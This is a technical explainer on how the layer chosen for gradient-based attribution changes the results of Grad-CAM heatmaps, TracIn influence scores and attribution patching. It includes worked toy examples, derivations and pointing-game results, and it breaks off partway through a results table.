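# How the choice of layer changes gradient-based attribution

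## Where gradient attribution requires a choice of layer

Gradient-based attribution methods explain a neural network's behaviour using derivatives. A derivative measures how fast one number changes when another changes slightly. If an image classifier gives a photo a high score for "dog", the derivative of that score with respect to a quantity inside the classifier roughly indicates how much that quantity contributed to the score. Researchers use derivatives in this way to score parts of an input, training examples, and components inside the model. Separate communities developed these uses, but *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that the techniques are largely the same and differ mainly in what they score.

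All of these uses also require choosing a layer at which to take the derivatives, which is a practical problem because the choice often changes the result.

### A small network and its gradients

A layer multiplies its input numbers by its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), adds up the products, and usually applies a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The values a layer produces for one input are its activations.

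Picture a network with two inputs, a hidden layer of two units, and one output score:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = 2h_1 - h_2$$

For the input (1, 2) the hidden activations are 3 and 1, and the score is 5.

An activation gradient is the derivative of an output score with respect to a layer's activations. From the last formula, it is (2, −1) at the hidden layer. At the input, $x_1$ affects the score through both hidden units. A small increase in $x_1$ raises $h_1$ by the same amount, which contributes 2 to the derivative, and raises $h_2$ by three times as much, which contributes −3. The net derivative is −1. The same calculation for $x_2$ gives 3. Backpropagation does this arithmetic efficiently by starting at the output and working backwards one layer at a time, reusing each layer's result for the layer before. One backward pass yields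 the derivatives at every layer.

A parameter gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to a layer's weights. The loss measures how far the output is from its target, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. If the target is 4 and the loss is half the squared error, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score is 5 − 4 = 1. The parameter gradient for the two output weights is (3, 1), which equals the hidden activations. For a weight further back, the parameter gradient is the gradient at the unit it feeds into times the input it multiplies, so the weight from $x_2$ to $h_1$ gets 2 × 2 = 4.

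Early layers are near the input, and late layers are near the output. Papers also call them "shallow" and "deep", or "first" and "last". A layer's downstream network is everything the model computes between that layer and the model's output. An early layer has a long downstream network, and backpropagation must go through all of it to compute the gradient at that layer.

### Heatmaps over images

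A convolutional network is an image classifier whose layers slide small filters across a grid. Each filter produces a feature map, or channel, which is a grid of activations recording how strongly the filter responded at each position. Later layers apply their filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, so a cell in a late map depends on a larger area of the image and may respond to something like an animal's face. Many classifiers end with fully connected layers, where every unit takes input from every position, so the spatial layout is lost.

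Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, turned the activation gradients at one convolutional layer into a heatmap for a chosen class $c$:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $y^c$ is the score for the class before the network converts scores into probabilities, $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map, $A_{ij}^k$ is its activation at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of positions in the map. The first formula averages the gradient over the whole map to get one weight $\alpha_k^c$ for that channel. The second adds up the feature maps using those weights and keeps the positive part as the heatmap $L^c$. Negative values probably belong to other classes in the picture, and when Selvaraju and colleagues left them in, their error at locating objects rose from about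 60% to 75%. Because the gradient is averaged over the map, it affects only the weight of each channel, and any information about location comes from the activations.

Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer by default, because late layers respond to meaningful things like object parts and this is the latest point at which the network still has a spatial grid. The grid is coarse, with only 14 by 14 cells in VGG and AlexNet, two of the classifiers tested. The formula can also be applied to earlier layers, though Selvaraju and colleagues found that localisation got worse there.

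### Influence of training examples

The second use runs from a prediction back to the data. Influence is an estimate of how much a training example changed the model's behaviour on a test example, where "test example" means any example whose prediction someone wants to explain. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced a method called TracIn that starts from a single step of training. On seeing a training example $z$, gradient descent moves the weights $w_t$ a short distance against the gradient of the loss $\ell$:

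$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \nabla \ell(w_t, z)$$

The step size is $\eta_t$. Write $g_t(z)$ for the gradient in this formula, the one for example $z$ at the weights $w_t$. For a short step, the change in the loss on a test example $z'$ is roughly the test gradient times the distance moved, which gives

$$\text{drop in test loss} \approx \eta_t \, g_t(z) \cdot g_t(z')$$

The dot product multiplies the two lists of derivatives entry by entry and adds the results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states that a positive dot product means the update on $z$ will reduce the test loss, and a negative one means it will increase the loss. Garima and colleagues tested this approximation on a small digit classifier and found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss.

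TracIn adds these products up over training. Replaying every step is impractical, so the working version uses $k$ saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, g_i(z) \cdot g_i(z')$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient taken at the weights saved in checkpoint $i$ and $\eta_i$ is the step size around that time. Training examples with positive scores are proponents of the prediction, and those with negative scores are opponents. (Some later papers put a minus sign in front of the sum, which is worth checking before comparing scores.) Using a handful of checkpoints in place of the full path costs some accuracy.

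The gradient can cover every weight in the model, but that means computing and comparing a very long list of numbers for each training example, so people use only one layer. They usually choose the last weight layer, which turns the final activations into class scores. Garima and colleagues used it for their experiments on CIFAR-10 photos, DBPedia text and ImageNet photos. Their digit classifier, with 240,000 parameters, was small enough for them to use the whole network. They gave no rule for choosing a layer, and their conclusion lists layers among the inputs that need human judgment.

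The need to limit computation is a good reason to use only a few weights, but a weaker reason to choose the last ones. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, point out that implementations often use the last layer by default without saying so, and they argue for using the first layer instead. In a language model, the first weight layer is usually the word embedding, a table that holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The table is large, about 23 million parameters in BERT-base, but a sentence uses only the rows for its own words, so its gradient is zero in every other row and the calculation remains practical. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, report that the calculation is still restricted to selected layers in models with billions of parameters, with little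 consensus about which layers to select.

A dot product over all the weights is the sum of the dot products for each layer, and Vitel and Chhabra write whole-network influence in this form. A score from any one layer is a single term of this sum, so it leaves out the other layers' weights.

In the small network, the choice of layer can change whether a training example counts as a proponent or an opponent. The training example is again (1, 2), with a target of 4, and the test example is (3, −2), with a target of −10. The test example's hidden activations are 1 and 11, its score is −9, and the derivative of its loss with respect to the score is again 1. The gradients on the two output weights are (3, 1) for the training example and (1, 11) for the test example, and their dot product is 14. On the four first-layer weights, the dot product is −5. The training example is therefore a strong proponent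 when measured on the last layer, an opponent on the first layer, and a moderate proponent on the full network, where the dot product is 14 − 5 = 9. The case is invented and its numbers were chosen for convenience, but it involves nothing unusual.

### Components inside a language model

The third use concerns the parts of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or word fragments) and looks up an embedding vector for each. Its layers then alternate between attention, in which several heads move information between token positions, and small feed-forward networks called MLPs, which process each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these layers as connected by a residual stream, which at each position is the sum of the original embedding and the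 outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from this sum and adds its output to it.

To find out which activations carry a particular piece of information, researchers use activation patching: they replace one activation with its value from another prompt and measure the change in output. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, works through an example with the model GPT-2 Small. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt has "Mary gave" in place of "John gave", so the right continuation becomes "John". The procedure goes like this:

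1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save all its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, but at one layer and one token position overwrite the residual stream with the saved clean value.
3. Let the remaining layers compute as normal, and record the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".
4. Repeat for every layer and position.

If a single replacement pushes the answer from "John" back towards "Mary", that activation held the information that differed between the prompts.

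The trouble is step 4. Every replacement needs its own run of the model, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion individual neuron activations to test for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching estimates the same effects from a gradient. Write $a_C$ and $a_R$ for the value of an activation on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and $P$ for the recorded difference in scores. The effect of the patch is then approximately

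$$(a_C - a_R) \cdot \frac{\partial P}{\partial a}\Big|_{a = a_R}$$

Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing an activation by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient of the output at the activation's original value. The gradient is taken with respect to the activation because the weights stay fixed. The method can put clean values into the corrupted run or, as Kramár and colleagues do, corrupted values into the clean run.

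Two forward runs and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of patching every activation in the model. Nanda estimates a saving of around 30,000-fold for patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) explains that the estimate misses curvature, because a patch moves the activation a finite distance and the slope may change along the way.

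The backward pass computes gradients throughout the model, so the default is to score every component, or every layer and position of the residual stream, without picking a layer in advance. Researchers still face that choice when they compare the scores or decide whether a "component" is a whole layer, a head or a single neuron.

### A different question or a different estimate

Taking the gradient at a different layer can change what someone is asking. In the small network, $x_1$ and $h_2$ both counted against the score. These results are compatible because $x_1$ is an input and $h_2$ is a feature the network built from both inputs. Similarly, the gradient at the pixels of a photo measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, while the gradient at a middle layer measures its sensitivity to the mid-level features formed there.

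A change of layer can also change how well a score answers a question without changing the question itself. Influence is the clearest case. For a given training run, the amount a training example changed the model's loss on a test example is the same whatever layer is chosen, so a last-layer score and an embedding-layer score are two estimates of the same quantity. Someone looking for bad training data usually wants to know this quantity for the model they trained, in which weights outside the last layer also changed. A last-layer score can be defended as the exact answer to a narrower question, about a model whose other weights stay fixed. Garima and colleagues likewise describe the last-layer version of a competing method as treating the lower layers as frozen.

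Formally, Grad-CAM heatmaps computed at different layers measure the importance of different features. Most people, though, stretch the heatmap over the photo and read it as a picture of where the evidence for "dog" is, and on that reading heatmaps from two layers are competing estimates of the same thing. In attribution patching, patching layer 3 and patching layer 9 are different interventions with different true effects, and the error in the gradient estimate can also differ between them. A low score at layer 3 might mean that the activation hardly matters, or that the gradient approximated its effect poorly.

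Testing which layer gives better attributions requires a standard from outside the gradient calculation. Backpropagation computes the derivative correctly at every layer, but that derivative may not be a good proxy for what someone wanted to know. For heatmaps, the standard is often the known location of the object. For influence, it can be whether the prediction changes after retraining without the highest-scoring examples. For components, it is the result of the exact intervention.

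Object location is easy to check, but it is a weaker standard because the classifier doesn't always rely on the object. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a model to tell doctors from nurses on biased search results, and their heatmaps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. A heatmap centred on the stethoscope would have looked more sensible but described the model less accurately. They also compared heatmaps with the effect of covering up patches of the photo, which tests the model more directly. Grad-CAM's rank correlation with that effect was 0.254, which was the highest among the existing single methods they compared but still not high.

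Retraining comes closer to measuring what influence is supposed to mean, but it takes far more compute. Zhang and colleagues note that limited compute often rules out such tests, and that a set of scores can do well on one metric and badly on another. Component attribution is the easiest of the three to check, because attribution patching approximates a quantity that a researcher can measure exactly, at the same layer and on the same pair of prompts, with one more run of the model.

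## What the mathematics says about changing the layer

Some of the differences between attributions computed at different layers follow from the arithmetic of backpropagation alone. The derivations below show which properties of an attribution still hold when the layer changes, and why the proofs for some methods apply at only one layer.

### A total that stays the same

Write $a_l$ for the activations of layer $l$ and $\delta_l$ for the activation gradient of the score $y$ there. In a ReLU network the next layer computes

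$$a_{l+1} = D_{l+1}\,(W_{l+1}\,a_l + b_{l+1})$$

Here $W_{l+1}$ is the matrix of weights and $b_{l+1}$ holds the biases, constants that a layer adds to each unit's sum (the small network had none). $D_{l+1}$ is a diagonal matrix of switches, with a 1 for every unit whose sum is positive and a 0 for every unit that ReLU sets to zero. A convolution has the same form, with many repeated weights in the matrix. A small enough change in $a_l$ flips no switches, so the chain rule gives

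$$\delta_l = W_{l+1}^{\top} D_{l+1}\,\delta_{l+1}$$

Moving the gradient one layer towards the input sets the entries for inactive units to zero and multiplies the result by one more weight matrix. In the small network, the hidden gradient is (2, −1) and the first-layer weights are (1, 1) and (3, −1), which gives (−1, 3) at the input, as before. A gradient near the input therefore depends on the weights and on/off states of all the later layers, while a gradient at the last hidden layer depends only on the output weights.

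A common attribution score multiplies each activation by its gradient. Substituting the two formulas into each other shows what happens to the sum of these products from one layer to the next:

$$\delta_{l+1}\cdot a_{l+1} = \delta_l\cdot a_l + \delta_{l+1}\cdot D_{l+1}b_{l+1}$$

Without biases the last term vanishes, so the sum is the same at every layer, and at the output it is the score. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) proves the identity this way, layer by layer. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) uses a shorter argument. Multiplying the input of a bias-free ReLU network by a positive number $k$ multiplies its output by $k$, and differentiating both sides with respect to $k$ at $k = 1$ gives the same result.

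Changing the layer changes how the total attribution is divided among the units, but not the total itself. The input (3, −2) produced hidden activations of 1 and 11 and a score of −9. Gradient times activation is (2, −11) at the hidden layer and (−3, −6) at the input. Both pairs add up to −9, but one hidden unit raised the score and neither input did.

A similar rule holds for weights. If you multiply every weight in one layer by the derivative of the score with respect to that weight and add up the results, you get the score, whichever layer you pick. Influence scores have no such rule because they multiply the gradients of two different examples, which is why the small network's influence score could be 14 on its last layer and −5 on its first.

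Biases break the conservation of the total. Suppose the first hidden unit gets a bias of 4. For the input (3, −2) the hidden activations become 5 and 11, and the score becomes −1. The hidden products are 10 and −11, which still add up to −1, while the input products are −3 and −6 as before and add up to −9. The missing 8 is the bias of 4 times the gradient of 2 at that unit. Carrying the same bookkeeping through all the later layers gives

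$$y = \delta_l\cdot a_l + \sum_{m>l}\delta_m\cdot D_m b_m$$

Srinivas and Fleuret proved this identity for the input layer, and *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) confirmed it numerically to within about $6\times10^{-16}$, which is rounding error. In *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020), Fu, Hu and colleagues proved the version for any layer of a convolutional network.

Gradient times activation leaves the bias term's part of the score unexplained, so the size of that term matters in practice. Fu and colleagues measured it on 1,000 images with five well-known classifiers and found that it was small compared with the score at the last layers that still had a spatial grid, but large at shallow layers. Srinivas and Fleuret count any constant that the gradient misses as an implicit bias, including the running averages in batch normalisation (a step that rescales activations using statistics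 from training). They observed that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones, which are the parameters labelled as biases. Curved activation functions add implicit biases too. Most transformers use such functions, so the plain sum of gradient times activation generally changes between their layers.

### Integrated gradients at a hidden layer

A gradient at a single point can also miss an effect completely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it flattens at $x = 1$, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero and $x$ receives no attribution.

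Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input $x$, and multiplies that average by the distance moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)\,dt$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 along half of the line and 0 along the other half, so the attribution to $x$ is ½ × 2 = 1. With several inputs, the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. This holds because multiplying each gradient by the movement of its input and summing over the inputs gives the rate at which the output changes along the line, and integrating that rate gives the total change.

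The same mathematics applies when the variables are hidden activations instead of pixels or words. Splitting the network at a hidden layer gives $F(x) = G(H(x))$, where $H$ computes the hidden activations and $G$ is the downstream network. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) describes two ways to integrate gradients at that layer. One follows a straight line between the hidden activations for the baseline and those for the input. The other moves the input along a straight line and follows the resulting path of the hidden activations, which is usually bent. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) introduced the bent-path score under the name conductance, and *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) showed that conductance is integrated gradients along that path.

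Both paths start at $H(x')$ and end at $H(x)$, so both totals equal $G(H(x)) - G(H(x'))$, the original change in output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the total depends only on the endpoints for any such path. In the small network with the added bias, the hidden activations at the baseline (0, 0) are 4 and 0, and the score is 8. Moving to (3, −2) changes the score by −9. The input attributions are −3 and −6. The hidden attributions are 2 × (5 − 4) = 2 and −1 × (11 − 0) = −11. The attributions at each layer now sum to −9 because the bias is present at both the start and the end.

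Every layer satisfies completeness, so this requirement, though reasonable, can't be used to choose a layer. It also doesn't determine how to divide the credit within one layer. Suppose the downstream network outputs the smaller of two activations, which move from (0, 0) to (1, 3). If they move in a straight line, the first activation is always the smaller one, so it gets all the credit. If the first activation instead rises to 1 before the second leaves 0, the second gets all the credit.

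Adding axioms does not help in choosing a layer, because the uniqueness theorems single out a method for a given set of variables, and changing the layer changes the variables. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that path methods are the only ones to satisfy four axioms, including completeness, and proved that integrated gradients is the only path method that always treats interchangeable variables alike. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) found the claim about path methods to be false as stated. The claim relied on a theorem from economics about sharing costs, where greater demand never lowers the bill, and that theorem covers only paths on which no variable reverses direction. The 2022 paper restores the result for such paths by adding an axiom. However, hidden activations can rise and then fall as the input moves steadily from the baseline, so the restored theorem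 may not cover the path that conductance follows. *How Important Is a Neuron?* offers no uniqueness proof for conductance and defends it only as the natural definition.

At every layer, an attribution map also faces a trade-off between accounting for the output and staying the same wherever the network behaves as one fixed linear function. Srinivas and Fleuret proved that no map with $D$ entries can in general do both, because a linear function of $D$ variables has $D$ weights plus a bias, one number more than the map can hold. They give a piecewise-linear function that equals $3x_1 + x_2$ at both (4, 4) and (1.5, 1.5). With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives (10, 6) at the first point and (2.5, 3.5) at the second, so the ranking of the two inputs reverses although the local slopes are identical. The part of a ReLU classifier that follows any hidden layer is also piecewise linear,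 so the proof applies at every hidden layer.

### Where Grad-CAM has a proof

For Grad-CAM the mathematics does favour one layer, though only in some networks. Grad-CAM generalises an older method, class activation mapping or CAM, which requires a particular ending: global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by its average, and then one linear layer. Leaving out the final bias, the score for class $c$ is

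$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k\Big)$$

where $w_k^c$ is the weight from channel $k$ to the class. The expression in brackets is the CAM heatmap. It has one value per position, and the average of those values is the score.

Differentiating the score with respect to $A_{ij}^k$ gives $w_k^c/Z$. This doesn't depend on $i$ or $j$, so the gradient is the same at every position, and its average, the Grad-CAM weight, is also $w_k^c/Z$. The Grad-CAM heatmap is therefore the CAM heatmap divided by $Z$, with negative values set to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues derived this relationship, and rescaling the map for display removes the factor of $1/Z$. According to Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, it holds for the widely used ResNets, GoogLeNet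 and DenseNets. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, point out that CAM maps are usually also adjusted before display, either by dropping negative values or by shifting the minimum to zero, and that the displayed values then no longer add up to the model's output.

One layer further back, the gradient starts to vary from place to place, because in a real image different units are active in different places. If every unit between that layer and the pooling step were active, an ordinary convolution with stride 1 would send back equal gradients everywhere except near the edges. The variation carries information about location, which Grad-CAM loses by averaging the gradient over all positions.

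If a channel has two positions with activations (1, 1) and gradients (3, −1), the average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM gives (1, 1) and marks both positions as equally important. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives (3, −1). Increasing the activation at the first position would raise the score, and increasing it at the second would lower it. Since the activations are equal, all the information about location was in the gradients, which Grad-CAM averages.

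Averaging can also change the total. With activations (2, 0) and the same gradients, the elementwise product is (6, 0) and Grad-CAM gives (2, 0). The totals differ whenever gradients and activations are correlated across positions. Fu and colleagues proposed a variant, XGrad-CAM, that corrects the total by giving more weight to gradients where the activation is large, and here it gives (6, 0). On the first example it still gives (1, 1), because a method with one weight per channel can't reverse the sign at a single position.

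Draelos and Carin's HiResCAM multiplies gradients and activations elementwise and sums over channels. At the pixels it becomes gradient times input. They prove that it gives each position's exact contribution to the class score when a network goes straight from its last convolutional layer to one fully connected layer, without pooling. Each position has its own weight in such a network, so Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients over positions can mislead even at the last convolutional layer. In their modified ResNet-34, the average distance between the Grad-CAM map and the exact contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. HiResCAM's distance was zero by construction, because its map equals the exact contributions in that network. On chest scans, the averaging sometimes led Grad-CAM to highlight the heart or the body wall for a finding in the lungs, while HiResCAM on the same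 model highlighted the lungs.

The proof does not cover networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG, or earlier layers of any network, and Draelos and Carin state that neither method has a guarantee in these cases. The elementwise product still obeys the sum rule, apart from biases, but each term no longer equals the effect of removing its activation. Setting an activation to zero can flip switches downstream, which changes the gradients of the other activations. Fu and colleagues measured this mismatch by zeroing whole feature maps, and again found it small at the last spatial layers and large at shallow ones.

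Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, give another reason why losing location does more harm at early layers. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over all positions and uses the result as that channel's weight everywhere in the image. If a late channel responds mainly to cats, its activations already separate a cat from the dog next to it. An earlier channel may respond to fur on both animals. Then only differences in the gradient between positions can separate them, and averaging removes those differences. Whether this matters for a particular model depends on how much its gradients vary between positions. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) found almost no difference between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for malware converted into images, and predicts a larger difference at intermediate layers.

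### What a last-layer influence score compares

Influence scores use parameter gradients, and these have a simple structure at the last layer. Let $h$ be the final activations, also called features, and let $e$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the class scores. For the usual classification loss, $e$ is the predicted probability of each class minus the correct answer, coded as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, so it is the output error. As in the small network, the gradient for the weight from feature $j$ to class $c$ is the product $e_c h_j$. The gradient for the whole layer is the table of all such products, known as the outer product $e h^\top$. For a second example with error $e'$ and features $h'$, the dot product of the two tables factors:

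$$(e h^{\top})\cdot(e' h'^{\top}) = (e\cdot e')\,(h\cdot h')$$

Last-layer TracIn is therefore error similarity times feature similarity, summed over checkpoints and weighted by step size. In the small network, the errors were 1 and 1 and the features were (3, 1) and (1, 11), which gives 1 × 14. If the features come from a ReLU, their dot product is never negative, so whether a training example is a proponent or an opponent depends only on the errors.

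This is a problem when nearly all examples share the same strong features. For example, a classifier might separate toxic comments from harmless ones. One of its final activations is 10 for almost every comment, and others are 1 for comments on particular subjects. The test comment is a toxic remark about someone's laziness, and the classifier's error on it is −0.4.

| Training comment | Error | Error similarity | Feature similarity | Influence |
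|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, about laziness | −0.5 | 0.20 | 101 | 20.2 |
| Toxic, unrelated subject | −0.6 | 0.24 | 100 | 24.0 |
| Harmless, unrelated subject | 0.6 | −0.24 | 100 | −24.0 |

Sharing a subject raises the feature similarity by only 1%, so an unrelated comment with a slightly larger error can rank above the related one. A training set with thousands of comments of each kind would produce large positive and negative scores that mostly cancel. Yeh and colleagues blame this kind of cancellation for poor last-layer results. They measure it with a cancellation ratio, which divides the sum of the sizes of the training gradients on some weights by how far those weights moved.

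The same factoring works for any fully connected layer. If $r$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the sums that a layer computes before its ReLU, and $a$ is the list of activations coming into the layer, then the layer's contribution to influence is $(r\cdot r')(a\cdot a')$. At the first layer of the small network, $r$ is (2, −1) for both examples, so $r\cdot r'$ is 5. The inputs (1, 2) and (3, −2) have a dot product of −1, so the layer's contribution is −5, and its negative sign comes from the inputs.

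As the layer moves towards the input, the activations become less processed and the gradient passes back through more of the network. A first-layer score compares more than surface features such as shared words, because it also includes the factor $r$. For a word embedding, the incoming activation only encodes which word is at a position, so $a\cdot a'$ is 1 if two words match and 0 if they don't. The gradients at the matching words then determine the score, and they depend on the whole downstream network.

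Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second. They first compare four pairs that contain the word "not". In two pairs with the same label, "not" turns liking into dislike ("I do not like him", "I do not like to read"), and the dot product of the gradients for "not" is 0.34. The dot product is −0.12 between the first of these and a pair with the opposite label, and −0.05 between the first and a pair that uses "not only", which isn't a negation. Sentences with no ordinary words in common can still get a score, because many language models add the same start and end tokens to every input. For two pairs that make similar points in different words, the gradients of those tokens have a dot product of 1.15, compared with −0.05 for an unrelated pair. These few invented sentences show that context can affect gradients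 at the first layer, but not how reliably it does.

The gradient at an early layer may contain more relevant information than the gradient at a late one, but still be a noisier measure of it. In a long downstream network, the pattern of switches can change abruptly between similar inputs, and each change alters the product of matrices that forms the gradient. Draelos and Carin attribute the grainy, "white noise" look of pixel-level heatmaps to this effect, called shattered gradients.

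### Heatmaps as parts of a weight gradient

Activation gradients and parameter gradients have so far looked like separate subjects. Rebuffi and colleagues connect them with a framework called extract and aggregate, based on the fact that a convolution uses the same weights at every position. The gradient for those weights is therefore a sum over positions:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W} = \sum_u r_u\,a_u^{\top}$$

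where $a_u$ holds the activations that the filter covers at position $u$, and $r_u$ is the gradient at its output there. Each term is an outer product like the one at the last layer. The extraction step keeps the terms separate, which shows how much each part of the image would contribute to changing the weights in a training step. The aggregation step turns each term into a single number, and the numbers form a heatmap.

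To cover places in the network that have no weights, Rebuffi and colleagues imagine inserting a layer that leaves its input unchanged, such as one that multiplies every channel by 1 or adds 0 to it. This doesn't change the model's output, but the inserted layer's weights still have a gradient. Different choices of inserted layer and different ways of aggregating produce different heatmaps. In the table, $\delta_u$ and $a_u$ are the gradient and the activations at position $u$.

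| Imaginary layer | Contribution of a position | Aggregation over channels | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0 | $\delta_u$ | Largest absolute value | Plain gradient |
| Multiplies by 1 | $\delta_u \odot a_u$ | Sum | Gradient times activation |
| 1 × 1 convolution that copies its input | $\delta_u a_u^{\top}$ | Overall size (norm) | NormGrad, $\lVert\delta_u\rVert\,\lVert a_u\rVert$ |

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and NormGrad is the method that Rebuffi and colleagues introduce. For the two-position example, the plain gradient gives (3, 1), gradient times activation gives (3, −1), and NormGrad gives (3, 1). Grad-CAM has no row because it averages the gradient before multiplying, so it never computes a separate contribution for each position. It fits the framework only when global average pooling follows, since the average then equals the gradient at every position.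 Using the imaginary layer seems harmless, since NormGrad maps made with it had correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 with maps computed from the real convolutions across nine layers of ResNet50 and VGG16.

TracIn uses the same weight gradient without splitting it up. At a convolutional layer it takes the dot product of the full sums for a training image and a test image, and expanding that product gives

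$$\Big(\sum_u r_u a_u^{\top}\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_v r'_v a_v'^{\top}\Big) = \sum_u\sum_v (r_u\cdot r'_v)(a_u\cdot a'_v)$$

with $u$ running over positions in the training image and $v$ over positions in the test image. Every influence score at such a layer is thus a sum over pairs of places, and in principle a heatmap could show which part of a training image influenced which part of a test image. Yeh and colleagues do the equivalent with words. One training comment had a score of −9.2 with a toxic test comment, and the shared word "lazy" accounted for −7.6 of it. With another test comment the same training comment scored −3.45, nearly all of it from the word "end".

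The shared algebra also means that changing the layer affects heatmaps and influence scores in the same two ways. It changes which activations enter the products and how much of the network the gradients have passed through.

### Questions for experiment

Grad-CAM's averaging is exact before global average pooling and can be harmful at other layers. These identities alone can't establish how harmful, because that depends on how the gradients of trained classifiers vary across an image. Tests such as the pointing game, which checks whether a heatmap's highest point falls on the named object, can show how quickly localisation gets worse as the layer changes.

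In training-data attribution, the factored formula explains how shared features could dominate a last-layer score. It doesn't establish that language models have such features, or that first-layer gradients are clean enough to do better. Retraining without the highest-scoring examples tests both at once. In attribution patching, the estimate is exact if the downstream network is linear between the two activation values, but the mathematics doesn't determine how the error from curvature (the Taylor error) varies with depth in a real transformer. Measuring that requires comparing the estimates with exact patches.

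## Localisation tests of image heatmaps at different depths

Researchers usually test how much Grad-CAM's maps worsen at layers other than the last convolutional one by checking whether the heatmap highlights the object named by the class.

### Example maps from shallower layers

Selvaraju and colleagues made an early comparison of layers when they introduced Grad-CAM, computing heatmaps for the class "tiger cat" at successive convolutional layers of AlexNet and VGG-16. The best-looking maps mostly came from the deepest layer, and the maps located the cat less and less well as the layers got shallower. They presented example images but no scores for this comparison.

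They explain this by the receptive field, the part of the image that can affect a unit. Units in shallow layers have small receptive fields, so they respond to local patterns that are useful mainly as input to the next layer, while units in later layers can respond to object parts.

They also tried a 200-layer ResNet, a network that adds each block's input to its output through a skip connection. The maps changed little between most neighbouring layers, and they separated a cat from a dog throughout the last group of blocks. In earlier layers, before the network shrinks its grid for that group, the maps no longer located the right animal. ResNets with 18 and 50 layers behaved similarly. Skip connections may partly explain why the maps changed so little within a group. They pass the gradient back almost unchanged there, so the channel weights should stay close to those at the last layer, where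 the proof applies. If so, the number of layers is a poor guide to how far back Grad-CAM still works in a ResNet.

### Pointing-game scores

Rebuffi and colleagues measured the effect with the pointing game. They used VGG16 and ResNet50, pretrained on ImageNet and adapted to PASCAL VOC, a set of photos with labelled object positions. For each object class present in a photo, they computed a heatmap and counted a hit if its highest point fell on the object or within 15 pixels of it. They averaged the hit rates over classes, using 4,952 test images.

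Many of these photos show one large object in the middle, so always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.6%. The same method scores 42.4% on a harder subset, where the object covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other kind of object is present.

At the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, Grad-CAM scored 90.3% on all images and 82.3% on the difficult ones. It did worse at every earlier layer, and at most of them it scored below the centre baseline, which always points at the middle of the image. In Rebuffi and colleagues' example maps for "tiger cat" on VGG16, only the one from the last layer is meaningful.

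Methods that don't average the gradient over positions lost less accuracy at earlier layers. The table gives the best single layer for each of six methods, with accuracy in per cent. ResNet50 has four stages of blocks and VGG16 has 13 convolutional layers.

| Method | ResNet50 best stage | All | Difficult | VGG16 best layer | All | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 90.3 | 82.3 | 13 | 86.6 | 74.0 |
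| Gradient times activation | 4 | 90.2 | 81.9 | 13 | 86.4 | 74.5 |
| Selective NormGrad | 4 | 87.4 | 77.0 | 13 | 86.0 | 72.6 |
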